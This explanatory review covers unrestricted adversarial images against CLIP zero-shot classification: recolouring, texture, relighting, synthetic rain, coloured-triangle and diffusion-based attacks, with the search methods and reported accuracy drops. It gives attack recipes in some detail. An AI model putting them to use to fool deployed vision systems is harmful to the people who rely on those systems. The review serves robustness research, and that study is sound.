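# Unrestricted and diffusion-generated adversarial images against CLIP zero-shot classification

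## What is an unrestricted adversarial example, and how does CLIP choose a label?

An adversarial example is an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, usually because someone designed it to. The textbook case in image classification is a photograph of a cat with a faint pattern of noise added. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier changes its label from "cat" to "dog". In an unrestricted adversarial example, the change does not have to be faint. The attacker may recolour the cat, put it in fog, photograph it from below, or use an image generator to produce a cat that never existed, as long as people still see a cat and the model labels it as something else.

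CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images by comparing them with short texts, so a user can give it any list of categories without training it on them. Larger systems that answer questions about pictures, such as the open model LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder and inherit its weaknesses.

### From picture to label

CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

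Zero-shot classification means labelling images without training on the classes in question. CLIP does this with the same matching process. The user writes one sentence per class, typically using the template "a photo of a {class}". The template helps because captions on the web are rarely single words, and because single words can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Radford and colleagues found that the template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added a further 3.5%.

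CLIP then scores each class by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image embedding u and the text embedding v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

CLIP chooses the class with the highest cosine. To get probabilities, it multiplies each cosine by the logit scale, a number learned in training and capped at 100. It then applies a softmax, which raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the sum of them all.

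Suppose CLIP has only two classes to choose from, and a photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.24 with "a photo of a dog". At a logit scale of 100, the scores are 27 and 24. The odds for cat are e³, or about 20 to 1, so CLIP assigns about 95% probability to cat and 5% to dog. But the cosines differ by only 0.03. The image embedding is about 74.3 degrees from the cat text embedding and 76.1 degrees from the dog one. Any change to the image that reduces cat's lead in cosine by more than 0.03 changes the label to dog. For example, the cat cosine could fall by 0.02 while the dog cosine rises by 0.011.

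These values are realistic. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*. They never saw a negative cosine between an image and a text, and their values generally ranged from about zero to about 0.4. Even a good match scores far below 1, and the scores for different classes fall within a narrow range. Multiplying by the logit scale widens the gaps between them, which produces confident-looking percentages without changing which class scores highest.

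The percentages also depend on the list of classes. Adding 998 classes to the example, each with a cosine of 0.20, lowers the probability of "cat" from 95% to 51%, although the image and the winning class stay the same. Whether an image is adversarial therefore depends on the list too. For example, an image that CLIP mistakes for a lynx can't cause that error in a system whose list doesn't include "lynx".

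### The small-budget attack

Any claim about a model's robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes it transfers to the victim model.

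Most research limits the attacker's capabilities with a distance budget. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 means that no pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 4. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so the attacker can make many tiny changes or a few big ones. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every one of them by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, and so does changing only 37 of them from 0 to 1.

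Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct class. The standard tool is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. The attacker moves every value a small step α in that direction, then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker repeats this many times, often from several random starting points. When Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find images with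 much higher loss inside the same budget.

Against CLIP, the procedure lowers the image's cosine similarity with the correct sentence and raises it with a rival, and a very small budget is enough. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, ran two strong variants of this attack for 100 steps each against the larger ViT-L/14 version. ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255, a change they describe as completely imperceptible. Their method FARE and the earlier TeCoA retrain the image encoder on attacked images to resist such changes.

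The budget is a poor measure of what people notice, though. Brightening a photograph of an animal by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel value by about 25/255, about six times the limit of 4/255, but people would still recognize the same animal.

### Three sets of mislabelled images

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to image x, and o(x) for its true label, the class that a careful human viewer would give it. The o stands for "oracle". Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, separate three sets of errors, which in slightly simplified notation are:

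- Constrained: { x + δ : x is a natural image, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ) }
- Unrestricted: { x : f(x) ≠ o(x) }
- Natural: { x : x is a natural image, f(x) ≠ o(x) }

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size under the chosen norm, and ε is the budget. The sets are nested, because every natural error is a constrained example with δ = 0, and every constrained example is also an unrestricted one.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines the constrained set more narrowly than some other work, requiring a starting image that the classifier already labels correctly. This requirement affects how to interpret attack success rates. CLIP mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet without any attack, so counting those images as successes makes an attack look stronger than it is. Song and colleagues also include only images that look legitimate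 to people, which excludes random static, since it has no true label for the model to get wrong.

The best-known collection of natural adversarial examples is ImageNet-A. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, deleted every one that two ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers could recognise, and then picked clear, single-object pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs, had 8,925 after the filter and 1,452 after removing repetitive errors, and kept 80. The finished set has 7,500 images, and the group estimates that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, scored around 2%. The photographs are unaltered, so a defence against small changes has nothing to remove.

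Some later work uses the word "natural" more broadly. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to synthetic pictures, on the premise that a good image generator approximates the set of realistic images. If "natural" means unmodified photographs, as it did for ImageNet-A, these pictures are unrestricted examples but not natural ones.

### Why a person has to look

Carlini and colleagues point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes to an image don't alter its true class. When the perturbation budget is small, an attacked image of a cat therefore keeps its dataset label, "cat", and a computer can count successful attacks without a person checking the images.

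Without a limit on how much the image can change, we can't assume that the new image keeps the original's label. An attacker could replace the cat photograph with a photograph of a dog, and CLIP would correctly answer "dog" even though the original label was "cat". Distinguishing this from a real attack requires o(x), which only people can supply. Human judgement is therefore part of the condition f(x) ≠ o(x) itself, rather than a separate quality check.

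Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, define the unrestricted set as the images that a generator produces for class y and that the model does not label y. A computer can check this definition, but it relies on the class requested from the generator, not on what the picture shows. If the attacker asks for a cat and the generator draws a dog, the image counts as a success even when the model correctly labels it a dog. Dai and colleagues warn that older generators produce such flipped-label images and that a success rate does not reveal them.

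### Where the idea came from

Researchers knew early on that distance budgets were a stand-in for perceptual similarity. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues listed fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work. Song and colleagues went further in 2018 and did without an original image. In their example, an attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but a real attacker could make a new one, with another font or size, that drivers recognise and the classifier does not.

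They built such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. They fixed the class to draw, such as a handwritten 3, and searched for a vector whose picture the target classifier mislabelled. One penalty kept the search near a random starting vector so that the results would vary. Another kept it to pictures that a second classifier still labelled a 3. They then showed each picture to five workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and took the majority vote as the true label.

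The targets included two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof. The proofs guaranteed that attacks changing each pixel by at most 0.1 of the full range would succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the defences, because the proofs assume a different threat model, in which the attacker can only change each pixel by a limited amount.

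Those two success rates measure how often workers accepted a picture as the intended digit, because the search kept only pictures that the classifier got wrong. For most digits the rate was above 80%. For the digit 1 it was 48.3% against the first classifier and 57.3% against the second, so workers did not recognise about half of the supposed successes as 1s.

Later in 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest of the same name. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get its full code and weights and could submit any image. A defence would fail if it confidently labelled even one image "bicycle" when every human judge called it an obvious bird, or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. To stop a model from winning by always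 abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. Brown and colleagues chose the two classes because people almost never confuse them. They required the human judges to be unanimous, whereas Song and colleagues had accepted a majority. Unanimity makes the true label certain but excludes every picture that is even slightly odd.

Distance budgets are still useful. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but they defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Unrestricted attacks need separate study because a model that withstands small changes may still fail against them.

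### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most recent attacks have replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, established the standard method. In training, they mixed each image with a random amount of Gaussian noise, on a scale of 1,000 levels from almost clean to pure static, and trained a network to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure static, subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches level zero. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation by running this process on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels in one pass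 at the end. They also let a text prompt influence every step through cross-attention, which feeds the encoded words into the denoising network. Guidance steers the image towards a condition by adding another term at each step, such as the gradient of a classifier's score for "cat". An attacker can use such a term to push the victim model's prediction towards "dog" while the prompt still specifies a cat.

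### What the attacker changes

The attacks on CLIP and its relatives differ in how much of an original photograph they keep. Appearance attacks keep the whole composition and alter colour or texture, often with a simple formula that has few adjustable settings. Scene attacks change the light, weather or viewpoint. In editing attacks, a diffusion model redraws a real photograph, with the process steered to fool the classifier, and the result resembles the original but differs from it everywhere. Generated images have no original and start from noise and a class name or description. These categories overlap in practice. Lin and colleagues changed only the internal representation of the class word in a prompt, but the pictures that fooled their classifier differed from the starting ones in colour, background, viewing angle, style and pose.

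## Can a change of colour or texture alone flip CLIP's label?

A change of colour alone can flip CLIP's label. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 2.2% when an optimiser recoloured each image. The evidence on texture is less direct. CLIP often classifies an object by its texture when texture and shape suggest different classes, but texture attacks have mostly targeted other classifiers.

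Colour attacks are older than CLIP. The methods below date from 2018 to 2022 and give the attacker progressively more control over which colours go where.

### Three ways to recolour an image

The simplest method shifts every colour in the picture by the same amount. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that people name objects by shape more than by colour. They converted each image to HSV, which describes a pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (its colourfulness, with 0 for grey) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue components, a rough measure of brightness). The attack keeps the value and shifts the other two:

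H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1,  S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1),  V′ = V

The "mod 1" makes hue wrap around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps saturation between 0 and 1. The same two numbers, δ_H and δ_S, apply to every pixel, because separate random shifts would cover the picture in visible noise. The program needs only the model's predicted label. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs, stopping when the label changes. It starts with hue alone and gradually allows larger changes in saturation, so it tends to find mild changes before garish ones.

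Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A colour shift can be much larger than the changes covered by that training. For example, turning a pixel from pure red to pure green moves two of its three colour values across their full range. When VGG16 was trained on randomly colour-shifted pictures, it kept 69.1% accuracy under attack. Hosseini and Poovendran expected such a network to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve the object.

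A uniform shift can also turn faces green, which people notice at once. HSV's value doesn't closely match how bright a colour looks. Pure green and pure blue both have the maximum value, but green looks much lighter. *ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), addresses both problems. It works in Lab, a colour space designed to match human perception, in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. The attack keeps L fixed and changes a and b.

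ColorFool first uses a segmentation network, which divides a picture into labelled regions, to find the regions whose colours people are sensitive to:

- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation can take any shift that keeps all its pixels between green and yellow.
- Sky and water can take any shift that keeps all their pixels between green and blue.
- Everything else can take any shift in a and b.

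ColorFool tries random colour shifts within these limits, starting with small ones, and stops when the label changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues used it to attack ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, all convolutional networks, on pictures of objects and scenes. Their rules protect the colours of people and landscapes but not of other objects, so ColorFool can turn a lemon purple.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, replaced the handwritten rules with data. They built a library of real colour distributions from ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled regions. It covers 150 kinds of region, such as cars and mountains, with 20 distributions for each. To attack a photograph, the program draws one distribution for each kind of region in it and combines them, weighted by area, into a target. It then recolours every pixel with the same formula:

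x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here x is the pixel's three Lab values, μ is the photograph's average colour and μ_H is the target's. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that stretches and rotates the photograph's range of colours to match the target's. Because T acts on all three Lab values, it can also change lightness, which ColorFool can't do. Every pixel stays in place, and pixels that started with the same colour still match each other afterwards.

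The program samples 50 target distributions and keeps the one that brings a surrogate model closest to a mistake. It then follows the surrogate's gradient for 15 steps to adjust the nine entries of T, each by at most 0.2. It repeats this procedure ten times and keeps the best result.

Yuan and colleagues tested six convolutional networks and three vision transformers, but not CLIP. On the surrogate, ResNet-18, Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.9% of images, almost the same as the two older attacks they ran for comparison, the uniform shift (93.4%) and ColorFool (93.0%). ResNet-18 mislabelled 16.1% of the unaltered images. Natural Color Fool's advantage is that it transfers better to other models, which a later section covers.

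### An optimised colour attack on CLIP

The attack that Nie and colleagues ran on CLIP works like the "curves" tool in a photo editor. For each colour channel, a curve assigns a new level to every old one. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes an earlier attack of this type, Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which builds each curve from K straight pieces with one parameter per piece. When every parameter equals 1/K, the image doesn't change. The optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the classifier fail, while a penalty keeps them close to 1/K to limit the colour change.

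Nie and colleagues used 50 optimisation steps and 64 pieces for each of the three colour channels, which gives the attacker 192 numbers to adjust. An ordinary pixel attack on a 224-by-224 image can adjust 150,528 values separately, so it can place a pattern anywhere. A colour curve can't do this, because it gives all pixels with the same level of red the same new level. Even so, the attack did almost as much damage as the pixel attacks in the same paper, which reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 4/255. The 63.9% starting point matches the paper's ImageNet accuracy for its default model, CLIP ViT-B/16.

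Recolouring also survives blurring, unlike the fine patterns that pixel attacks add. Nie and colleagues designed a defence that uses a blurred copy of each image as a guide to the correct label, but it raised accuracy against the colour attack only from 2.2% to 3.7%.

The 2.2% figure reflects CLIP's failures but doesn't measure how often a person would have labelled the same images correctly. With 64 pieces, a curve can become steep enough to produce harsh, unnatural colours. Nie and colleagues report accuracy on the recoloured images without human labels, so it's unclear how many are unrestricted adversarial examples in the strict sense.

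### Fruit in unusual colours

CLIP also struggles with unusual colours when nobody is trying to fool it. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) noticed that CLIP could confuse a yellow eggplant with other yellow things, such as a lemon, and tested the effect of unusual colours on fruit in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*.

The colour variants are based on a public dataset of 37 classes of produce. ChatGPT grouped the class names by colour, which gave nine colours, and every colour was combined with every class to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". For each phrase, 20 images were collected from the web. Irrelevant images were removed by hand, and the remaining 6,050 were filed under the original 37 classes. CLIP-RN50, a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, scored 81.02% on the original test set and 51.25% on the colour variants.

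This is a distribution test, meaning that it measures average accuracy on a new kind of image. Gare and colleagues didn't search for images that CLIP gets wrong or adjust any image after seeing CLIP's prediction. An attacker can try many colours on the same object and keep whichever one works. In the HSV attack, the first random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, but allowing up to 1,000 tries per image cut its accuracy to 5.7%. CLIP's 51.25% is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy against an attacker who chooses the colours.

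Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but their test doesn't isolate colour. The new set includes sketches, drawings and artificially coloured fruit, and it comes from a web search rather than the original dataset. Searching for the same 37 names without colour words would have provided a control. The hand-filtering may also have missed some wrong labels. At 20 images per phrase, the search could have returned at most 6,660 images, so the filter removed no more than about one in eleven, which seems low for phrases like "purple lemon". On the other hand, the 333 phrases include ordinary combinations such as "yellow lemon", which make the test easier, so CLIP's accuracy on the strangely coloured fruit alone could be lower than 51.25%.

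Better text descriptions didn't narrow the gap. Gare and colleagues scored a large pool of descriptive words against images and added the best matches for each class to CLIP's prompts. Accuracy rose to 55.09% on the colour variants and 85.63% on the standard test set, leaving a gap of 30.5 points, compared with 29.8 points with ordinary prompts.

### Transferring and distorting texture

A texture attack changes an object's surface but keeps its outline. The best-known example is tAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues describe as adding the texture of another image to the one under attack. Such methods usually measure texture by how strongly different features in a pretrained network occur together, regardless of their position in the image. The attacker then adjusts the pixels until these statistics resemble those of the second image and the classifier gives the wrong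 label. For instance, a cat could take on some of the look of tree bark.

The same group also made a colour attack, cAdv. According to Shamsabadi and colleagues, it removes a photograph's colour and recolours it with a neural network, adjusting that network for each image until the classifier fails. They list its targets as ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, all conventional networks.

A literature search found no study that ran a texture-transfer attack on CLIP. The closest is *When Surfaces Lie*, in which Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made photographs look as if they were printed on crumpled paper or cloth. They generated a height map from ripples at three scales, which spread from random centres and faded with distance. The map's slope determined how far each part of the picture moved, and its height determined how bright that part became.

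The attack chooses the ripples' strength, frequency and other settings with a genetic algorithm, which tries a population of settings, keeps the best, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation. The algorithm ranks settings that change the label above all those that don't, and ranks the successful ones higher the closer the image stays to the original. The attack needs CLIP's output probabilities but not its gradients.

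Hu and colleagues used wrinkles to attack four CLIP models, testing them on 300 photographs in 30 categories from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They report that the wrinkles consistently lowered accuracy. But the wrinkles also bend outlines, so the drop isn't due to surface appearance alone. The group used the AI model GPT-4o to score how natural the images looked, and these scores don't establish whether people would still name the object correctly.

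### Does CLIP go by shape or by texture?

The cue-conflict test measures how much a model relies on texture, without using an optimised attack. Each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Most people would call this a cat. A model's shape bias is the share of its shape-or-texture answers that follow the shape. If a model labels 30 of 100 such images by shape, 30 by texture and 40 as something else, its shape bias is 50%, even though it labelled only 30% of the images by shape.

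CLIP follows shape more often than comparable classifiers, but it often follows texture instead. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared two CLIP models with two supervised models, which learned from labelled classes rather than captions. One model of each kind was a vision transformer and the other was ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. CLIP's shape bias was 7 points higher for one architecture and 12 points higher for the other. The best CLIP score was 46.4%, so even that model followed texture slightly more often than shape. Vishniakov and colleagues contrast this with the 87% reported in earlier research for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

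*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) found the same advantage in a larger comparison of 84 CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers. Bigger CLIP models didn't necessarily have a stronger shape bias. Of two trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs, ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points below the smaller ViT-B/32.

Both groups also used ImageNet-X, which labels ordinary ImageNet photographs by what is unusual about them. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models did better than ImageNet classifiers of the same overall accuracy on photographs with unusual colours or textures. But Vishniakov and colleagues found that texture was still the hardest factor for all four models they tested, relative to each model's overall error rate. Because these photographs are real, their conflicts are milder than those in cue-conflict images or in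 the diffusion-generated textures and materials of ImageNet-D, a test set covered later.

In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's texture bias was strong early in training and then declined. They tested saved copies of one ViT-B/16 model from random initialisation to epoch 65. For each cue-conflict image, they gave CLIP only two descriptions, one naming the shape and one the texture. The model's sensitivity to random noise followed a similar path. The researchers suggest that CLIP first learns local patterns and later more abstract, shape-based features, although the parallel declines don't prove a common cause.

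Further training on ImageNet can reverse much of this progress. Tu and colleagues measured shape bias after several kinds of fine-tuning:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot CLIP) | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| CoOp | 54.9% | 47.2% |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9% | 48.7% |

Standard fine-tuning trains the model as an ordinary classifier with fixed classes. Contrastive fine-tuning uses the same ImageNet pictures but still matches them with text, as in CLIP's original training. Its much smaller losses suggest that the training objective, rather than the pictures, causes most of the decline. CoOp and Tip-Adapter are weaker evidence for this explanation because they leave the image encoder unchanged. CoOp learns new prompts, and Tip-Adapter adds a small component that draws on stored examples.

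Image resolution also affects how much a model relies on texture. Tu and colleagues found that, among ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones raised ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 45% to 33%. Choosing between the two by ImageNet accuracy alone would therefore favour the model that relies more on texture.

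## Do changes of light, weather and viewpoint flip the label?

Changes of light, rain and viewpoint can all flip CLIP's label in edited images. In the most effective attack, a small triangle of coloured light lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model from 93% to 11%. There is less evidence from real objects in front of a camera. In the one trial that allows a direct comparison, the effect was about half as large in real scenes as in edited images.

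These attacks adjust a few physical settings, such as the position of a lamp or the angle of an object, and a program draws the resulting picture. The colour-curve attack adjusted 192 numbers, whereas relighting a photograph with three lamps takes 12, adding a triangle of light takes nine, and turning, moving and resizing an object takes six.

### Why the model's scores are enough

Projected gradient descent uses the model's weights to calculate how to change the input. An attacker without the weights can still estimate this by changing one setting at a time and watching the model's scores. Each estimate takes about 12 extra images when there are 12 settings, but about 150,000 when the attacker varies each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 photograph.

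Having the weights wouldn't help much here, because the gradient would also have to pass through the program that draws the scene. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) rotate objects using a diffusion model and point out that the model's denoising steps make gradients hard to use.

Three of the four attacks below use an evolutionary method called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which repeats four steps:

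1. Draw a batch of settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Produce the image for each one and run the model on it.
3. Rank the settings by how close they bring the model to a mistake.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best settings, and stretch it along the combinations that worked.

The fourth attack uses a genetic algorithm, like the wrinkle attack. All four need the model's scores for every label, so an attacker who sees only the winning label has less information than the attacks require.

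### Relighting a photograph

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack. It places three light sources in a photograph, each with a position c (two numbers), an intensity I and a radius r. The light that one source adds at a point z is

F(z) = I · exp(−‖z − c‖² / 2r²)

The light falls to 61% of its peak at a distance r from the centre and to 14% at 2r. The attack adds the three light sources together and passes the result to IC-Light, a diffusion model that relights photographs. IC-Light redraws the whole picture to match the new lighting rather than only brightening some pixels.

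The search is meant to lower CLIP's probability for the correct label. One penalty discourages visible differences from the original image, estimated by comparing the two images' features in a pretrained network. Another keeps the three lamps apart, since otherwise they can all drift to the same spot and act as a single lamp.

CMA-ES works best on problems with 3 to 300 variables, according to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives*, and this one has 12. The search tests 20 lighting set-ups per round for up to 200 rounds, so it can produce up to 4,000 relit versions of one photograph. A full run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

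The attack lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open reproduction of CLIP, from 97% to 46%. Relighting the images with random lamps, without any search, lowered it to 71%, which is about half of the drop. Some of that half may come from IC-Light blurring or altering details as it redraws an image, rather than from the new lighting. Relighting each photograph to match its original lighting would show how large this effect is.

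The relit pictures also look less natural. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate naturalness on a four-point scale. The originals scored 3.65, the randomly lit versions between 2.24 and 2.56, and the optimised ones between 2.11 and 2.17.

### Adding rain

The rain attack comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*. Its first stage has a single setting. The program takes a fixed layer of rain and blends it into the photograph with a weight w between 0.02 and 0.7:

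I₁ = (1 − w) · I + w · R

Here I is the photograph and R is the rain layer. The program chooses w to shrink the gap between CLIP's similarity scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, while penalties limit the visible damage. This stage alone flips few labels. Its best success rate on Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14, a CLIP model from Meta, was 12.7%.

The second stage keeps that weight and searches over the rain itself. Six parameters set the brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur of the drops, and the program draws them at several sizes at once. It also adds lamps with the same bell-shaped falloff as in the illumination attack. These don't relight the scene through a diffusion model. They multiply each pixel by a gain:

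G = 0.5 · L + 0.5

L is the light reaching the pixel. Where L is 0, the gain is 0.5, so parts of the picture far from any lamp lose half their brightness. Further penalties keep the average gain near a reference level and discourage glaring spots.

CMA-ES then minimises a margin loss, where S is CLIP's similarity score:

loss = max(0, δ − (S_rival − S_correct))

The loss reaches zero only when the highest-scoring wrong label leads the correct one by at least δ. Suppose δ is 0.02 and a photograph of a cat scores 0.27 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog", so the loss is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If adding rain changes the scores to 0.24 and 0.25, CLIP already labels the photograph "dog", but the loss is still 0.01. The search continues until "dog" leads by at least 0.02, so that a slight further change is less likely to restore the correct label.

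The drops cause most of the loss in accuracy. The full attack lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by 62 points, compared with 36 for a version without the lamps and 12 for a version without the multi-scale drops. Removing the lamps weakened the attack by 26 points on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest model, and by only 9 to 12 points on the other three. These results don't support the conclusion by Hu, Chen and colleagues that the lighting matters mainly for larger models.

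They also say the first stage gives the second a good starting point. In their ablations, they vary the first stage's settings but never remove it, so it's unclear whether the attack needs two stages. All the rain is synthetic, and they leave fog, haze and snow for future work.

### A triangle of coloured light

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use a much simpler change, which they call MSLA. The program draws one semi-transparent coloured triangle on the photograph. It first places a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r, then picks three angles φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ and puts a corner of the triangle at each:

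xᵢ = x + r · sin φᵢ,  yᵢ = y + r · cos φᵢ

Nine numbers define the triangle: two for the centre of the circle it fits in, one for the circle's radius, three for the angles and three for the colour. The radius can't exceed a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the largest possible triangle covers about 5% of a square photograph. At the standard transparency of 0.5, the triangle's colour and the original picture each contribute half of a pixel's value, which can change the pixel by far more than a budget like 4/255 allows.

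The genetic algorithm looks for the triangle with the lowest fitness value:

fitness = log(p + ε) − H

Here p is CLIP's probability for the correct label, ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and H is the entropy of CLIP's probabilities, which is high when CLIP spreads them over many labels. If CLIP gives 95% to "cat" and 5% to "dog" for a picture of a cat, the fitness is about −0.25. It falls to −1.39 at 50% each, and to −3.19 at 5% for "cat" and 95% for "dog".

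The algorithm starts with 50 random triangles. In each generation it picks parents by tournament, comparing a few candidates and keeping the one with the lowest fitness. It stops when CLIP's top label is wrong or after 200 generations. A full 200-generation run tests about 10,000 triangles on one photograph.

Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the attack's strength to this fitness function. OpenCLIP's accuracy under attack was 44% with the plain probability p, 31% with its logarithm, and 29% with both the logarithm and the entropy term. The drop from 44% to 31% is puzzling, because a tournament depends only on which candidate has the lower value, and taking a logarithm never changes that order. If the algorithm works as described, the first two versions should perform about equally well.

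### One test set, four models

All three attacks use Liu and colleagues' test, which has 300 photographs from COCO, ten for each of 30 categories such as bananas, buses, dogs and stop signs. The four models are OpenCLIP, Meta-CLIP, OpenAI's CLIP and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, which is the largest.

Liu and colleagues also ran two older attacks for comparison, one that casts a shadow on the object and one that adds a patch of natural-looking light. Both come from research on fooling traffic-sign classifiers, and Liu and colleagues changed only the target model. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

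| Attack | OpenCLIP (B/16) | Meta-CLIP (L/14) | EVA-CLIP (G/14) | OpenAI's CLIP (L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural light | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Optimised relighting | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Rain | 35 | 42 | 58 | 54 |
| Triangular light | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The triangle did the most damage on every model, although it changes the smallest part of the picture. Even random relighting did more damage than the optimised shadows and natural light. This may be due more to settings designed for traffic signs than to CLIP's resistance to shadows.

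With only 300 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap between rain (54%) and relighting (51%) on OpenAI's CLIP is too small to interpret. Hu, Chen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the gap arises because this model resists local structural changes better. But the triangle is also a local change, and OpenAI's CLIP did worse against it than any other model did.

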